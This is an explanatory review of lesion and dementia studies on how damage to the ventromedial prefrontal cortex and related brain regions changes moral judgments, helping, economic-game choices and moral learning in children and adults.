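In dilemmas where someone must die so that others can live, the patients said yes to the sacrifice 61 percentage points less often than the healthy group. All 11 healthy people said they would turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but none of the patients did. All but one of the healthy people would also sacrifice one person in a vaccine test to save millions, and again none of the patients would.

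The patients understood what would happen if they refused. In interviews about the trolley problem, four of the five said they could not do it because it was too distressing or painful ("hurts too much").

van Honk and colleagues explain this with two ways of valuing an action. A person may have learned from experience that a kind of action is bad and avoid it out of habit, or may work out where the action will lead this time and judge it by the result. In rodents, choices based on expected results depend on the basolateral amygdala. On this account, people who lose it are left with the habitual aversion to killing, however many lives are at stake. The interviews also fit a simpler explanation, that the patients felt more distress at the thought of killing than other people do. The two could both be true.

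Damage to the vmPFC raises the number of utilitarian answers, and damage to the basolateral amygdala lowers it. These are opposite effects on one measure, whereas a double dissociation requires two separate abilities. The number of utilitarian answers alone does not show which process the damage changed, because a person may say yes to a sacrifice out of either weak aversion to harm or strong concern for the result.

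Conway and Gawronski (2013) devised a way to estimate these two tendencies separately by adding dilemmas in which the harm brings no overall benefit and both principles forbid it. A convincing double dissociation would need such separate estimates from both groups of patients.

The two studies also differ in ways that make a direct comparison risky. The vmPFC patients suffered their damage as adults, while the amygdala patients were born with the disease that caused theirs. The vmPFC patients differed from other people only on emotional dilemmas, while the amygdala patients differed on both personal and impersonal ones. The South African study of the amygdala patients also had no comparison group of people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

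That last gap matters because the amygdala may not be unique in this respect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring region essential for memory, gave fewer utilitarian answers and showed stronger bodily arousal. Other studies of hippocampal damage have given conflicting results.

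Still, the opposite results rule out one simple explanation of the 2007 study, that any brain damage makes people more likely to approve of a sacrifice.

### Dementia

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys tissue in the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. In its behavioural variant, the first signs are changes in personality and social conduct. Capitani and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of moral decisions in neurodegenerative disease, most of which included people with this variant. They conclude that people with the variant consistently lean towards utilitarian answers, while people with Alzheimer's disease usually keep their aversion to harming others even as their memory and reasoning decline. If so, general mental decline does not explain the change in moral judgment.

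One study compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew moral norms and could judge impersonal dilemmas, but the frontotemporal group had trouble with quick, emotional moral judgments. In another study, 19 people with Parkinson's disease made much the same moral decisions as healthy people. People with motor neurone disease also seem to judge fairly normally unless they have frontotemporal dementia too.

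"Consistently" is too strong, however. In a study of 26 people with the behavioural variant, the patients made normal decisions but felt abnormally good afterwards, with 61.5% reporting that they felt "extremely good" after high-conflict choices. Several of the 17 studies measured things like moral emotions or knowledge of social norms instead of using sacrificial dilemmas, so fewer than 17 support the utilitarian pattern.

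The pattern also varies. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients gave more utilitarian answers on low-conflict personal dilemmas, where the 2007 patients had always refused the utilitarian option. These answers were more common in patients with less tissue in the vmPFC. But the disease also affects the amygdala, the front of the temporal lobes and the insula, a region folded deep inside the side of the brain. Perhaps these patients had begun to lose the explicit rules as well as the emotion. The study in which patients felt "extremely good" offers slight support for this, since their unusual feelings were associated with poorer knowledge of social norms.

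Frontotemporal dementia therefore gives the lesion results some support, mainly through the contrast with Alzheimer's disease, but it is a poor guide to what the vmPFC does on its own.

### The greater good or less aversion to harm

Utilitarianism asks people to care about everyone's happiness, so it is odd that patients who lack empathy make utilitarian judgments. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* examines this puzzle. According to Capitani and colleagues' summary, seven patients in the study explained their decisions mainly in terms of kindness, altruism and following rules. This suggests that a patient who would push someone off a bridge to save others is not necessarily callous. But people are often wrong about why they made a judgment, and this disease tends to reduce insight.

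Healthy people can reach the same moral judgment in different ways. Some evidence suggests that utilitarian judgments take effort. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes findings that people with greater working memory give more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and that a distracting task slows utilitarian answers but not others. As its title indicates, caring less about other people's distress also predicts utilitarian answers.

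The brain-scanning study *Cold or calculating?* found that healthy people were more likely to make counterintuitive utilitarian judgments both if they enjoyed effortful thinking and if they scored high on psychoticism, a trait that involves low empathic concern and antisocial tendencies. Only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex during these judgments. This area is involved in guilt and concern for others, and vmPFC lesions often include it.

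The evidence favours weaker aversion to harm as the explanation for the vmPFC patients' judgments. They answer quickly and without the usual bodily response, and they have little empathy in daily life. They are also lenient towards someone who tries to poison another person and fails, which concern for the greater good would not explain. But they reject harming others for selfish reasons about as often as anyone else, so their answers, at least, do not show simple indifference to harm.

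Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe a rival account of what the patients have lost, in which the vmPFC integrates different considerations into an overall judgment. They note that its precise function remains unclear. If the region weighs an emotional reaction against the expected result, damage should disrupt the weighing but not the reaction. That does not obviously explain why the patients' answers shift mostly in one direction instead of becoming erratic. The missing skin responses also suggest that the reaction itself is weaker. But the region could plausibly help both to produce the reaction and to weigh it.

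All of these dilemmas are imaginary, which is a particular problem when studying people who so often act differently from what they say. The questions in the 2007 study took the form "Would you...?", so the answers are partly predictions about oneself. Van Honk and colleagues cite research in which answers to such dilemmas match real decisions in medicine and war, but that does not show that the answers of a patient like EVR would match his own decisions. In an economic game played for real money, which Koenigs and colleagues discuss, vmPFC patients turned down unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger, and earned less as a result, so they did not seem to be coolly maximising their gains.

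## How willingness to help other people changes

Answering a question about a runaway trolley requires no sacrifice, and EVR's case had already shown that someone can give good answers and still behave badly. Researchers have therefore also tested what patients do when helping somebody takes money or effort. People with vmPFC damage usually do less for strangers than other people do, but in a few games they appear more generous.

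### Working for a stranger

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) asked people to squeeze a handle to earn money. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Most earlier lesion studies of the vmPFC had fewer than ten patients. The lesions were small, averaging about 3 cubic centimetres, and most came from bleeding around the brain.

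Participants first squeezed as hard as they could, so that the researchers could match the task to each person's strength. They then received 150 offers, each a choice between resting for one credit and squeezing at 30% to 70% of full strength for two to ten credits. The researchers converted the credits into a cash bonus of up to £5. The bonus was for the participant on half the offers and for a stranger on the other half.

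The stranger was a member of the research team, and participants saw only a gloved hand waving from behind a door. The researchers told participants that the stranger would not know about the task, so they had no reason to hope for thanks or a favour in return. No participant reported doubting that the stranger would get the money.

The vmPFC patients earned 27% less for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24% less than patients with damage elsewhere. They earned about as much for themselves as the other two groups did.

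This makes apathy an unlikely explanation. Apathy is common after brain damage and might make people help less, but it should also make them earn less for themselves. The three groups also had similar scores on an apathy questionnaire. The vmPFC patients were less sensitive to effort than healthy people, accepting 81% of the easiest work offers compared with 92%. But this was true whether they were working for themselves or for the stranger, so it doesn't explain why only the stranger lost out.

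The task also avoids a weakness of games in which people divide up money. In those games, people keep less when they give more, so a patient who gives little may care less about the other person or may just want the money more. In this task, helping took effort, but the money participants earned for the stranger did not come out of their own bonus.

Lockwood and colleagues measured how much effort put people off with a formula:

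value of an offer = reward − K × effort²

The higher a person's K, the more effort reduces the value of a reward. Suppose an offer pays 6 credits and requires an effort of 6 on the model's scale. With a K of 0.1, the effort reduces the offer's value by 3.6 credits to 2.4, which is more than the 1 credit for resting. If K doubles to 0.2, the offer is worth −1.2 credits and the person should rest. The vmPFC patients' K was 2.18 times that of patients with damage elsewhere when the stranger would benefit, but only 1.02 times when the patients themselves would benefit. All three groups had a higher K for the stranger than for themselves, so the damage seems to have enlarged an ordinary bias.

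Even after choosing to work, the vmPFC patients squeezed hard enough on only 87% of trials for the stranger, compared with 95% for themselves. Healthy people managed about 97% for both. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality", and it resembles the gap between what EVR said and what he did. The squeezing is weaker evidence than the choices, because the vmPFC patients did not differ reliably from patients with damage elsewhere in how much less force they used for the stranger.

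### Different effects within the region

The sample was large enough to compare patients with damage in different parts of the vmPFC. Damage on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including the subgenual cingulate cortex, was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself. Damage further to the side, on the underside of the lobes, had the opposite association. But this comparison was only with other vmPFC patients, so it does not show that the damage made those patients kinder than before.

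If both results hold up, a group of "vmPFC patients" may include people whose lesions change their behaviour in opposite directions. The group's average would then depend on which patients the researchers recruited, and this could explain some of the disagreement between small studies.

A study of learning supports the result for the inner surface but not the one for the side. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points became money for the participant in some rounds and money for a stranger in others, and in the rest they were shown on the screen but worth nothing.

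When playing for the stranger, the vmPFC patients chose the better symbol 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did better when nobody would benefit, so they could learn which symbol to choose. Neither comparison group did reliably worse when playing for the stranger than when nobody would benefit.

The researchers modelled this learning as a series of corrections:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

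The number α is the learning rate. Someone who expects 50 points and receives 100 raises their estimate to 60 if α is 0.2, or to 75 if it is 0.5. The model allowed different learning rates for good and bad surprises. The vmPFC patients learned less from good results for the stranger than from good results for no one, and more from bad results for the stranger than from bad results for themselves. Their estimate of the value of a symbol that was good for the stranger therefore tended to rise slowly and fall quickly.

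But the vmPFC patients also responded differently to their own rewards. Both comparison groups chose more accurately for their own money than for worthless points, and the patients did not. Gueguen and colleagues suggest that real money may have lost its usual advantage over hypothetical rewards for these patients. If so, the damage affected more than their concern for other people.

Damage to the subgenual cingulate cortex was again linked to the change towards the stranger. Earlier scans of healthy people had found activity in nearly the same spot when a stranger's reward was surprising, but not when their own was. Damage further to the side was linked to poorer learning for the stranger relative to oneself, although in the handle task it had been linked to more helping. The two tasks measure different things, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it less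 certain that such damage increases helpfulness. Both studies recruited patients from the same database of 453 people, and many patients probably took part in both, so their agreement about the inner surface is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

### Imagining distress and acting on it

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* found no sign that vmPFC patients avoid thinking about other people's feelings, which might have explained why they help less. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, 13 vmPFC patients chose whether to describe what the child looked like or to try to feel what the child was feeling. They chose the feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for healthy people. In a second task, all three groups chose to imagine another person's reaction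 to a picture about a third of the time.

With so few patients, the researchers could have detected only a fairly large difference. Choosing to feel what a child felt also helped nobody, so the patients may have been as willing as anyone to imagine distress but less willing to do something about it. An earlier experiment described in the same paper suggests this. Participants overheard somebody talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they could allocate money. Comparison participants gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

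### Accepting money to hurt someone

Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, studied harm rather than help. They tested 23 people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. In each of 82 trials, the participant chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money was always for the participant, but the shocks were for either the participant or someone else. The researchers did not give any shocks or pretend that they would, so the choices were hypothetical, which makes the task closer to the trolley problem than to squeezing a handle.

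They summarised each person's choices with a number κ (the Greek letter kappa):

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money from the more painful option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much better or worse that option seems overall. Someone with a κ of 0 considers only the money, and someone with a κ of 1 considers only the shocks. Suppose the painful option brings $6 more and four more shocks. For a person with a κ of 0.5, ΔV is 3 − 2 = 1, so they are likely to take it. For a person with a κ of 0.7, ΔV is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1, so they are likely to refuse.

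Patients with frontotemporal dementia had a lower κ than those with Alzheimer's disease. Across all 43 patients, a lower κ for shocks to others was associated with thinner tissue in the right vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. The association on the left was similar but just missed statistical significance. People who knew the patients reported that those with a lower κ for others broke more rules in daily life and seemed more callous, but were not more aggressive.

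This does not show that the thinning caused the change, and the study had no healthy group, so it can't show how far from normal anyone was. It is also unclear whether the patients had lost concern for others in particular. κ for shocks to oneself was not linked to the thickness of the region, but the people with frontotemporal dementia also minded shocks to themselves less than the people with Alzheimer's disease did, so perhaps all unpleasant outcomes had come to matter less to them.

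### The common currency hypothesis

The formula for κ assumes that people can weigh money against somebody else's pain, which seems to require a common scale. According to the common currency hypothesis, the vmPFC provides one. The original hypothesis concerned things like food and money. Messimeris and colleagues review an extended version, in which the same nerve cells also assign values to other people's welfare and to norms such as fairness. On a rival account, separate nerve cells, in the vmPFC or elsewhere, handle social values.

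Brain scans fit the general idea. Activity in the vmPFC tracks how much people like a snack or a piece of music, and it also predicts which charities they will give to. But these scans can't show whether the same cells respond each time.

If the vmPFC puts everything on one scale, as hypothesized, damage to it should disturb choices about food and money as well as choices about people. A general evaluation circuit in a language model would likewise matter for much more than morals. If damage destroyed the scale completely, people might have circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

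The evidence supports the first prediction fairly well. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it, and they are usually slow to adjust when a choice stops being rewarded. They are also less reluctant than other people to have contact with unsavoury characters, and less consistent when choosing between potential spouses. The evidence for the second prediction is weak. Some studies have found that patients make a few circular choices, but the effect is small. A more recent study found that patients' preferences varied more from one occasion to the next but still had a stable underlying order.

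The handle task results are evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis. If the vmPFC valued everything on a single scale, damage to it should have made patients undervalue their own credits too, but they worked as much for those as anyone else did. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the vmPFC gets its information about other people from elsewhere in the brain, and that a lesion might disrupt this information but spare what the region needs to value money. Lockwood and colleagues also found that damage in certain parts of the region made patients respond less to the size of a reward, and these parts overlapped with those linked to helping. The learning study and the dementia study both found changes in how patients treated outcomes for themselves. Together, the results suggest that the vmPFC values many kinds of things but that its parts are to some extent specialised.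 Researchers recording from single nerve cells in monkeys and people have begun to find some that may respond only to the social or only to the non-social side of a reward.

### Economic games

Economists measure generosity, trust and fairness with simple games played for real or promised money. Patients with vmPFC damage have played several of these games, and the results seem to conflict.

| Game and role | What the player does | Patients with vmPFC damage |
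|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Splits money with a stranger, who has no say | Gave less |
| Trust game, investor | Sends money, which triples on the way, and hopes to get some back | Sent more in one study, no difference in another |
| Trust game, trustee | Decides how much of the tripled money to return | Returned less |
| Ultimatum game, responder | Accepts a proposed split, or rejects it so that neither player gets anything | Rejected unfair offers more often, equally often or less often, depending on the study |
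| Public goods game | Decides whether to pay into a pot that grows and then pays out equally to everyone | Cooperated more |

In the trust game, a player can look generous without being generous. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino, 2013) tested ten vmPFC patients, ten patients with brain damage elsewhere and ten healthy people. As investors, they had an average of €9 to send or keep. The vmPFC patients sent €5.80, the other patients €3.70 and the healthy people €3.90.

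The participants also played against a computer that decided at random how much to return. Both comparison groups sent the computer about €1 more than they sent a person. Other research has found the same preference in healthy people, and the usual explanation is that people mind being betrayed as well as losing money, and a computer can't betray anyone. The vmPFC patients sent about the same amount to both. They were no more optimistic than the others about how much their partners would return, so misplaced faith in people does not explain it. If they had become more generous, they should also have returned more as trustees, but they returned an average of €4.10, compared with €5.72 for the healthy people.

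A 2009 study also found that patients with vmPFC damage were less trustworthy as trustees, which it attributed to a weaker sense of guilt. It found no difference in how they invested, but investors had an all-or-nothing choice and were told that their partners were in another city. Moretto and colleagues argue that these conditions could have hidden the effect.

In *Dissociable contributions of the prefrontal cortex in group-based cooperation* (2018), patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex cooperated more than comparison participants in a public goods game, and patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex cooperated less. According to Quartz's *A psychology experiment unexpectedly discovered a man who can’t cooperate*, players could keep $8 or share it, and overall they shared 38.5% of the time. One patient, whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was completely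 destroyed, never shared.

Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021), in *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, describe the inner parts of the prefrontal cortex as tracking the value of outcomes for oneself and others, and the outer parts as representing norms of cooperation and adjusting those values to fit. Damage to the outer parts would then weaken the influence of the norms, which would account for the behaviour of the dorsolateral patients. But this does not explain why vmPFC patients cooperate more than healthy people.

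Indifference to betrayal might explain why vmPFC patients look kinder in some games but not in others. Paying into a shared pot is partly a bet that other players will pay in too, and someone who doesn't mind being taken advantage of has less reason to hold back. In both games where the patients look kinder, the kind choice is also a gamble that could benefit them. They do less for the other person when they can get nothing in return, as in the dictator game, the trustee's role and the handle task. This explanation would reconcile most of the results, though the same patients would have to play all the games to test it properly.

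*The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that blunted emotion can't explain both the patients' answers to moral dilemmas and their refusals of unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In a later study that Messimeris and colleagues describe, vmPFC patients rejected more unfair offers than other people only when the money was an abstract sum to receive later, not when the cash was in front of them. Their refusals may therefore have had less to do with fairness than with how little a future payment meant to them. But *Necessary, Yet Dissociable Contributions of the Insular and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortices* reports that vmPFC patients were more willing than healthy people to accept unfair offers. No explanation so far covers all three results.

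Differences between the patients may be part of the explanation. The vmPFC lesions in the trust game study averaged about 33 cubic centimetres, more than ten times the average in the handle study.

### Whether helping depends on the region

Messimeris and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that the vmPFC may adjust people's choices without being strictly necessary for making them. Patients with vmPFC damage can still choose, and their choices usually differ only moderately from other people's. By contrast, damage to a group of structures deeper in the brain can completely stop people from adjusting their effort to the size of a reward. Other parts of the brain might compensate for a damaged vmPFC, since scans of people acting altruistically show activity across a network of regions, according to *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*.

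Jay Van Bavel worked on the public goods study, which concluded that the vmPFC was not necessary for group cooperation. But in *How neurons, norms, and institutions shape group cooperation*, Van Bavel, Pärnamets and colleagues (2022) describe the region as a hub that combines attention, feeling, memory and learning into a judgment of value. Both can be true if the hub influences cooperation but people can cooperate without it.

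The moderate effects may understate how much the vmPFC matters. Most of the patients in the studies that Messimeris and colleagues review had damage on only one side, and the intact side may have taken over some of the work. Another possibility is that the region is essential only for choices where an option's value depends on how its features combine. Salt, for example, improves soup but ruins coffee. One study found that vmPFC patients had trouble judging values of this kind but not values they could work out by adding up separate features.

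Lockwood and colleagues nevertheless call the vmPFC "necessary" in their paper's title, so the disagreement is partly about what that word means. Their patients still earned about three-quarters as much for a stranger as other people did. People therefore seem to need the region to help as much as usual, but they can still help when it is damaged.

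## Damage in childhood compared with damage in adulthood

EVR had learned how to treat people long before a tumour damaged his frontal lobes, so his case can't show whether a child needs the vmPFC to learn values.

A function can depend on a part of the body for learning but not for keeping what was learned. A child born deaf has great difficulty learning to speak, but someone who goes deaf at forty can still talk. If people need the vmPFC to learn values but not to keep them, damage in infancy should do far more harm than the same damage in middle age. If they need it only to act on values that other regions learn and store, the age at injury should matter much less. (Developers of language models face a similar question about whether values introduced early in training last longer than values added later.)

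### Two people injured in infancy

The best-known cases are two young adults whom Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described in 1999. One was a twenty-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at fifteen months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly reacted to punishment. As a teenager she lied, stole, abused people and ran away from treatment centres. She became pregnant at eighteen and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

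The other was a man of twenty-three who had lost part of his right frontal lobe in a tumour operation at three months. He had only mild difficulties in his first years at school and graduated, but he became much worse afterwards, perhaps because he no longer had the structure of the school day. He ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and neglected his child. Neither patient showed any guilt.

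Like EVR, both had normal intelligence, and in the Iowa Gambling Task they kept choosing the bad decks, as adults with vmPFC damage do. But they also lied, stole and were sometimes violent, whereas patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than other people (Greene and Haidt, 2002). The Iowa researchers had studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood and had not generally seen such behaviour.

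The two also reasoned poorly about right and wrong. They took a test developed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In one of its stories, a man steals a drug to save his wife's life, and the examiner asks whether he should have done it and why, then scores the reasons. People at the lowest of three levels think mainly about avoiding punishment, those at the middle level appeal to rules and what others expect, and those at the highest appeal to general principles. Both young adults reasoned at the lowest level, which most people outgrow by early adolescence. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, reports that EVR had scored between the middle and highest levels. Six other patients injured as adults also scored at the middle level or above.

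This suggests that the two never learned what EVR had learned and then failed to use. But the test measures how people justify an answer, and someone who knows that theft is wrong may still mention only prison when asked why. The man's lesion also extended well beyond the vmPFC, to the outer side of the frontal lobe.

### Seven people injured before the age of six

Much earlier, in 1948, Ackerly and Benton had described the same combination of average intelligence and very poor conduct in a man called J.P. A surgeon had found no brain tissue where his right frontal lobe should have been, and the left one had shrunk. At two or three he would wander more than a mile from home without fear. Later he repeatedly stole cars for joyrides, and he could not keep a job for more than a few months.

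Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, checked how often early damage leads to this profile. They studied every patient in the Iowa registry who had suffered prefrontal damage before birth or in their first 62 months, with little or no damage elsewhere, no family history of serious mental illness and a parent available to interview. Seven people, aged 4 to 32, qualified. Two of them are probably the 1999 patients, because they match in sex and cause of injury, and almost exactly in age at injury.

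Five of the seven fitted the profile. None of the three adults could live independently, and the schoolchildren with severe social problems needed special programmes to manage their behaviour. In a comparison group of seven people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes, three had mild social problems and none had severe ones. The psychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study, which could have biased the ratings. However, the parents' ratings of impulsiveness and emotional instability largely agreed with the psychologist's.

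One of the two exceptions was a six-year-old girl who had been operated on for a brain abscess at seven days old. She had severe social problems, but her IQ was 71, so her difficulties went beyond social behaviour. The other was a nine-year-old girl who got on well at school and had only occasionally been aggressive, towards her siblings.

The nine-year-old's case is hard to reconcile with the view that the vmPFC is the critical part. She had lost at least three-quarters of the inner strip on the underside of her right frontal lobe, and none of the other six had such severe damage there. Two children with severe social problems, including the girl with the abscess, had no visible damage to the surface tissue of the vmPFC. Both had damage to the nerve fibres beneath the frontal surface, which may have cut the vmPFC off from other regions. Even so, the series is better evidence about the prefrontal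 cortex as a whole than about the vmPFC.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that the nine-year-old's sex may have protected her. Some studies of adults suggest that social behaviour depends more on the right vmPFC in men and more on the left in women, and her damage was all on the right. But she was also the oldest of the seven when the damage occurred. And at nine, she may have been too young for its effects to show. The man in the 1999 study, for example, had seemed only mildly difficult in his first years at school.

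### A boy with a malformed vmPFC

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a fourteen-year-old boy whose left vmPFC had developed abnormally before birth. He had his first epileptic seizures at four, and at six he started to steal, lie and fly into rages. At about eleven he set fires at home and in church and threatened his mother with a knife. After his father restrained him to protect a sibling, B.W. waited until the next day, crept up behind him and hit him on the head with a wrench.

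B.W. is a boy with visible damage only on the left, so his case counts against the idea that the right side is the important one in males. His case also helps test whether early lesions are worse simply because they are larger, since two adults with lesions of about the same size in the same place had mild problems in daily life or none.

The comparison is not perfect, because surgeons who later operated on B.W. for epilepsy found abnormal cells that the scans had missed in his left amygdala and the surrounding tissue. Boes and colleagues doubt that these cells were the main cause of his behaviour. Surgeons often find abnormal tissue there in people with this kind of epilepsy, and very few of them behave as he did.

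B.W. reasoned at Kohlberg's lowest level, but he judged moral wrongs, especially hurting someone, to be worse than breaking a social convention. When asked why it is wrong to punch somebody in the face, he mentioned the pain, although his reason for not breaking a playground swing was that he might get detention. Early damage therefore doesn't always prevent a child from learning moral rules. But B.W. also attacked his father with a wrench, so his behavior, like EVR's, didn't match what he knew about right and wrong.

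### Why self-serving dilemmas separate the groups

Studies of early damage have mostly scored people's reasons, while studies of vmPFC damage in adults have mostly counted their decisions. Lloyd and colleagues say this makes the results almost impossible to compare. In 2014 Taber-Thomas and colleagues avoided the problem by testing eight people who had suffered vmPFC damage at sixteen or younger with the same kind of yes-or-no dilemmas as the 2007 study. They compared these people's answers with those of nine people who had early damage elsewhere in the brain, and with the existing answers of the six vmPFC patients and 12 healthy people from 2007 (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*).

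The results depended on what kind of conflict the dilemma involved:

| Kind of dilemma | Example | vmPFC damage in adulthood | vmPFC damage by sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial | Smother a crying baby to save a group | Said yes unusually often | Said yes unusually often |
| Helping others by breaking a minor rule | Lie to save others from physical harm | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
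| Self-serving | Kill an annoying boss | Nearly always said no, like healthy people | Said yes more often than every other group |

If vmPFC damage weakens the horror that leads many healthy people to refuse the sacrifice in sacrificial dilemmas, it should do so whether the damage occurs in childhood or adulthood. Both groups of patients should then accept the sacrifice more often than healthy people do.

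In a self-serving dilemma, there is no moral reason to commit the harmful act. Someone who learned as a child that killing is wrong can refuse by remembering the rule, even without feeling any horror, but someone who never learned the rule properly has much less to weigh against the convenience of being rid of the boss. Self-serving dilemmas can therefore reveal a gap in what a person has learned, while sacrificial ones mainly reveal a weak emotional response.

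The patients with early damage usually agreed to lie when it would protect someone, so they were not indifferent to other people's welfare. Their difficulty seems to be weighing it against their own interests, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014). Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalysed answers from criminals with psychopathy, who accepted self-serving actions more often than other criminals did.

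Among people with vmPFC damage, those injured before the age of five accepted self-serving harm most often, followed by those injured from the age of eight to their late teens. Those injured between 30 and 60 rarely accepted it. This would fit with children gradually learning the rules and then keeping them. But the two younger groups had only eight people in total, so one or two unusual patients could have produced the order. Nobody was injured in their twenties, so the results can't show when the learning is complete.

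The patients with early damage were also younger when they took the test. They were 17 to 37, while the other patients with vmPFC damage were 43 to 66. Perhaps younger people are more willing to say shocking things to a researcher.

### Whether the region teaches rules that survive its loss

Erik Asp, one of the lead researchers on the 2014 study, concluded that once a person has learned the basic rules, later vmPFC damage does not affect judgments about simple self-interest. In the University of Iowa's example, a child grabs another child's toy, which upsets the other child and perhaps a parent. The vmPFC would help the first child connect grabbing with the unpleasant result. After enough such experiences, the child would know the rule without needing the region. Gueguen and colleagues found that adults with vmPFC damage are poor at learning which choices reward a stranger, which fits this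 account.

However, the evidence that the rules survive comes from questionnaires. Adults with vmPFC damage say they would not harm somebody for their own convenience, but they do less work for a stranger and judge a person who tries and fails to poison someone leniently. They seem to keep the rule while losing some of the concern for others that normally goes with it. Whether they have kept the value depends on whether a value is what a person can state or what guides their actions.

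The results are more striking because young brains often recover from injury better than adult brains. Their healthy regions can take over the work of damaged ones. Even children who lose the entire left side of the cerebral cortex, which normally handles language, seem to end up with language problems milder than the social problems of the 1999 patients. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. If the vmPFC only helped people act on values they had learned using other brain regions, an infant's brain should have compensated for the damage at least as well as an adult's.

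But early damage may also disrupt how the rest of the brain develops. Boes and colleagues suggest that distant regions need to exchange signals with a working vmPFC to develop normally. If so, an early lesion could leave far more of the brain abnormal than a scan shows, and matching lesions by size, as in the comparison between B.W. and the two adults, would not make them equivalent. The child would still fail to learn, but the cause might lie in several regions.

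A bad upbringing is an unlikely explanation for the best-documented cases. The two patients from 1999 had stable homes, educated parents and well-behaved siblings, and B.W.'s parents were raising five other children who had no behavioural problems. The comparison groups with early damage elsewhere in the brain also help to rule out the general effects of serious childhood illness.

The damage could affect moral reasoning indirectly, through the child's upbringing. An impulsive child who hits people loses friends, and may leave school early or spend years in institutions. J.P.'s classmates strongly disliked him, and his school expelled him. Such children have fewer chances to learn how to get on with others, so damage that mainly caused impulsiveness could still leave them with poor moral reasoning as adults. In that case, the vmPFC would matter for learning values without being the place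 where the learning happens.

The small number of cases is the most serious weakness. The studies from 1999, 2009 and 2014 all drew on patients at the University of Iowa, and some people may appear in all three. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that there were too few cases to draw firm conclusions about age at injury. Eight more patients do not change that much, especially since some of them may already have been counted in 2009.

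Lloyd and colleagues see a similar trend across case reports from several research groups, with better moral reasoning in people injured later in childhood. However, their summary places a patient injured at seven at Kohlberg's middle level in the text and at the lowest level in the table. Studies of people injured as teenagers have given mixed results, and most of these injuries were blows to the head, which rarely damage just one region.

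*Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* (Chiasson, Elkaim and colleagues, 2017) provides some of the best evidence from outside Iowa. The study tested 15 children and teenagers in Montreal who had early damage to limited areas of the frontal or temporal lobes. Their moral reasoning was less mature than that of 15 healthy children, and the earlier the damage, the less mature it was. This supports the idea that early damage is worse. Because some of the patients had temporal lobe damage, it also suggests that moral learning depends on more than the vmPFC.

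## One region or a network: where the lesions lie

Adults, too, can become antisocial after damage that leaves the vmPFC intact. The most notorious example is Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people in 1966 while a tumour was growing in his right temporal lobe, though nobody can be sure that the tumour contributed. The link is clearer in two people whose surgeons removed the front of one temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. Both became irritable and emotionally unstable, and neither could go on working. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) also cites antisocial changes after damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and even the brainstem, although most of these patients also had more basic symptoms, such as sleepiness or overeating. Other people have lost large parts of both frontal lobes without becoming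 antisocial.

These cases show that decent conduct depends on more than the vmPFC. Several regions might each do a separate job that decent conduct requires, as safe driving requires both brakes and steering. Or the regions might form a single network that works badly once it loses any part.

### The review of 85 cases

de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues collected every case they could find, up to April 2018, of a lasting antisocial change after a limited lesion in or around the frontal lobes. They left out patients with dementia, mania or delusions. Of the 85 people they found, 37 had damage on only one side of the brain.

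| Side of the damage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Right only | 25 | 1 |
| Left only | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 34 | 14 |
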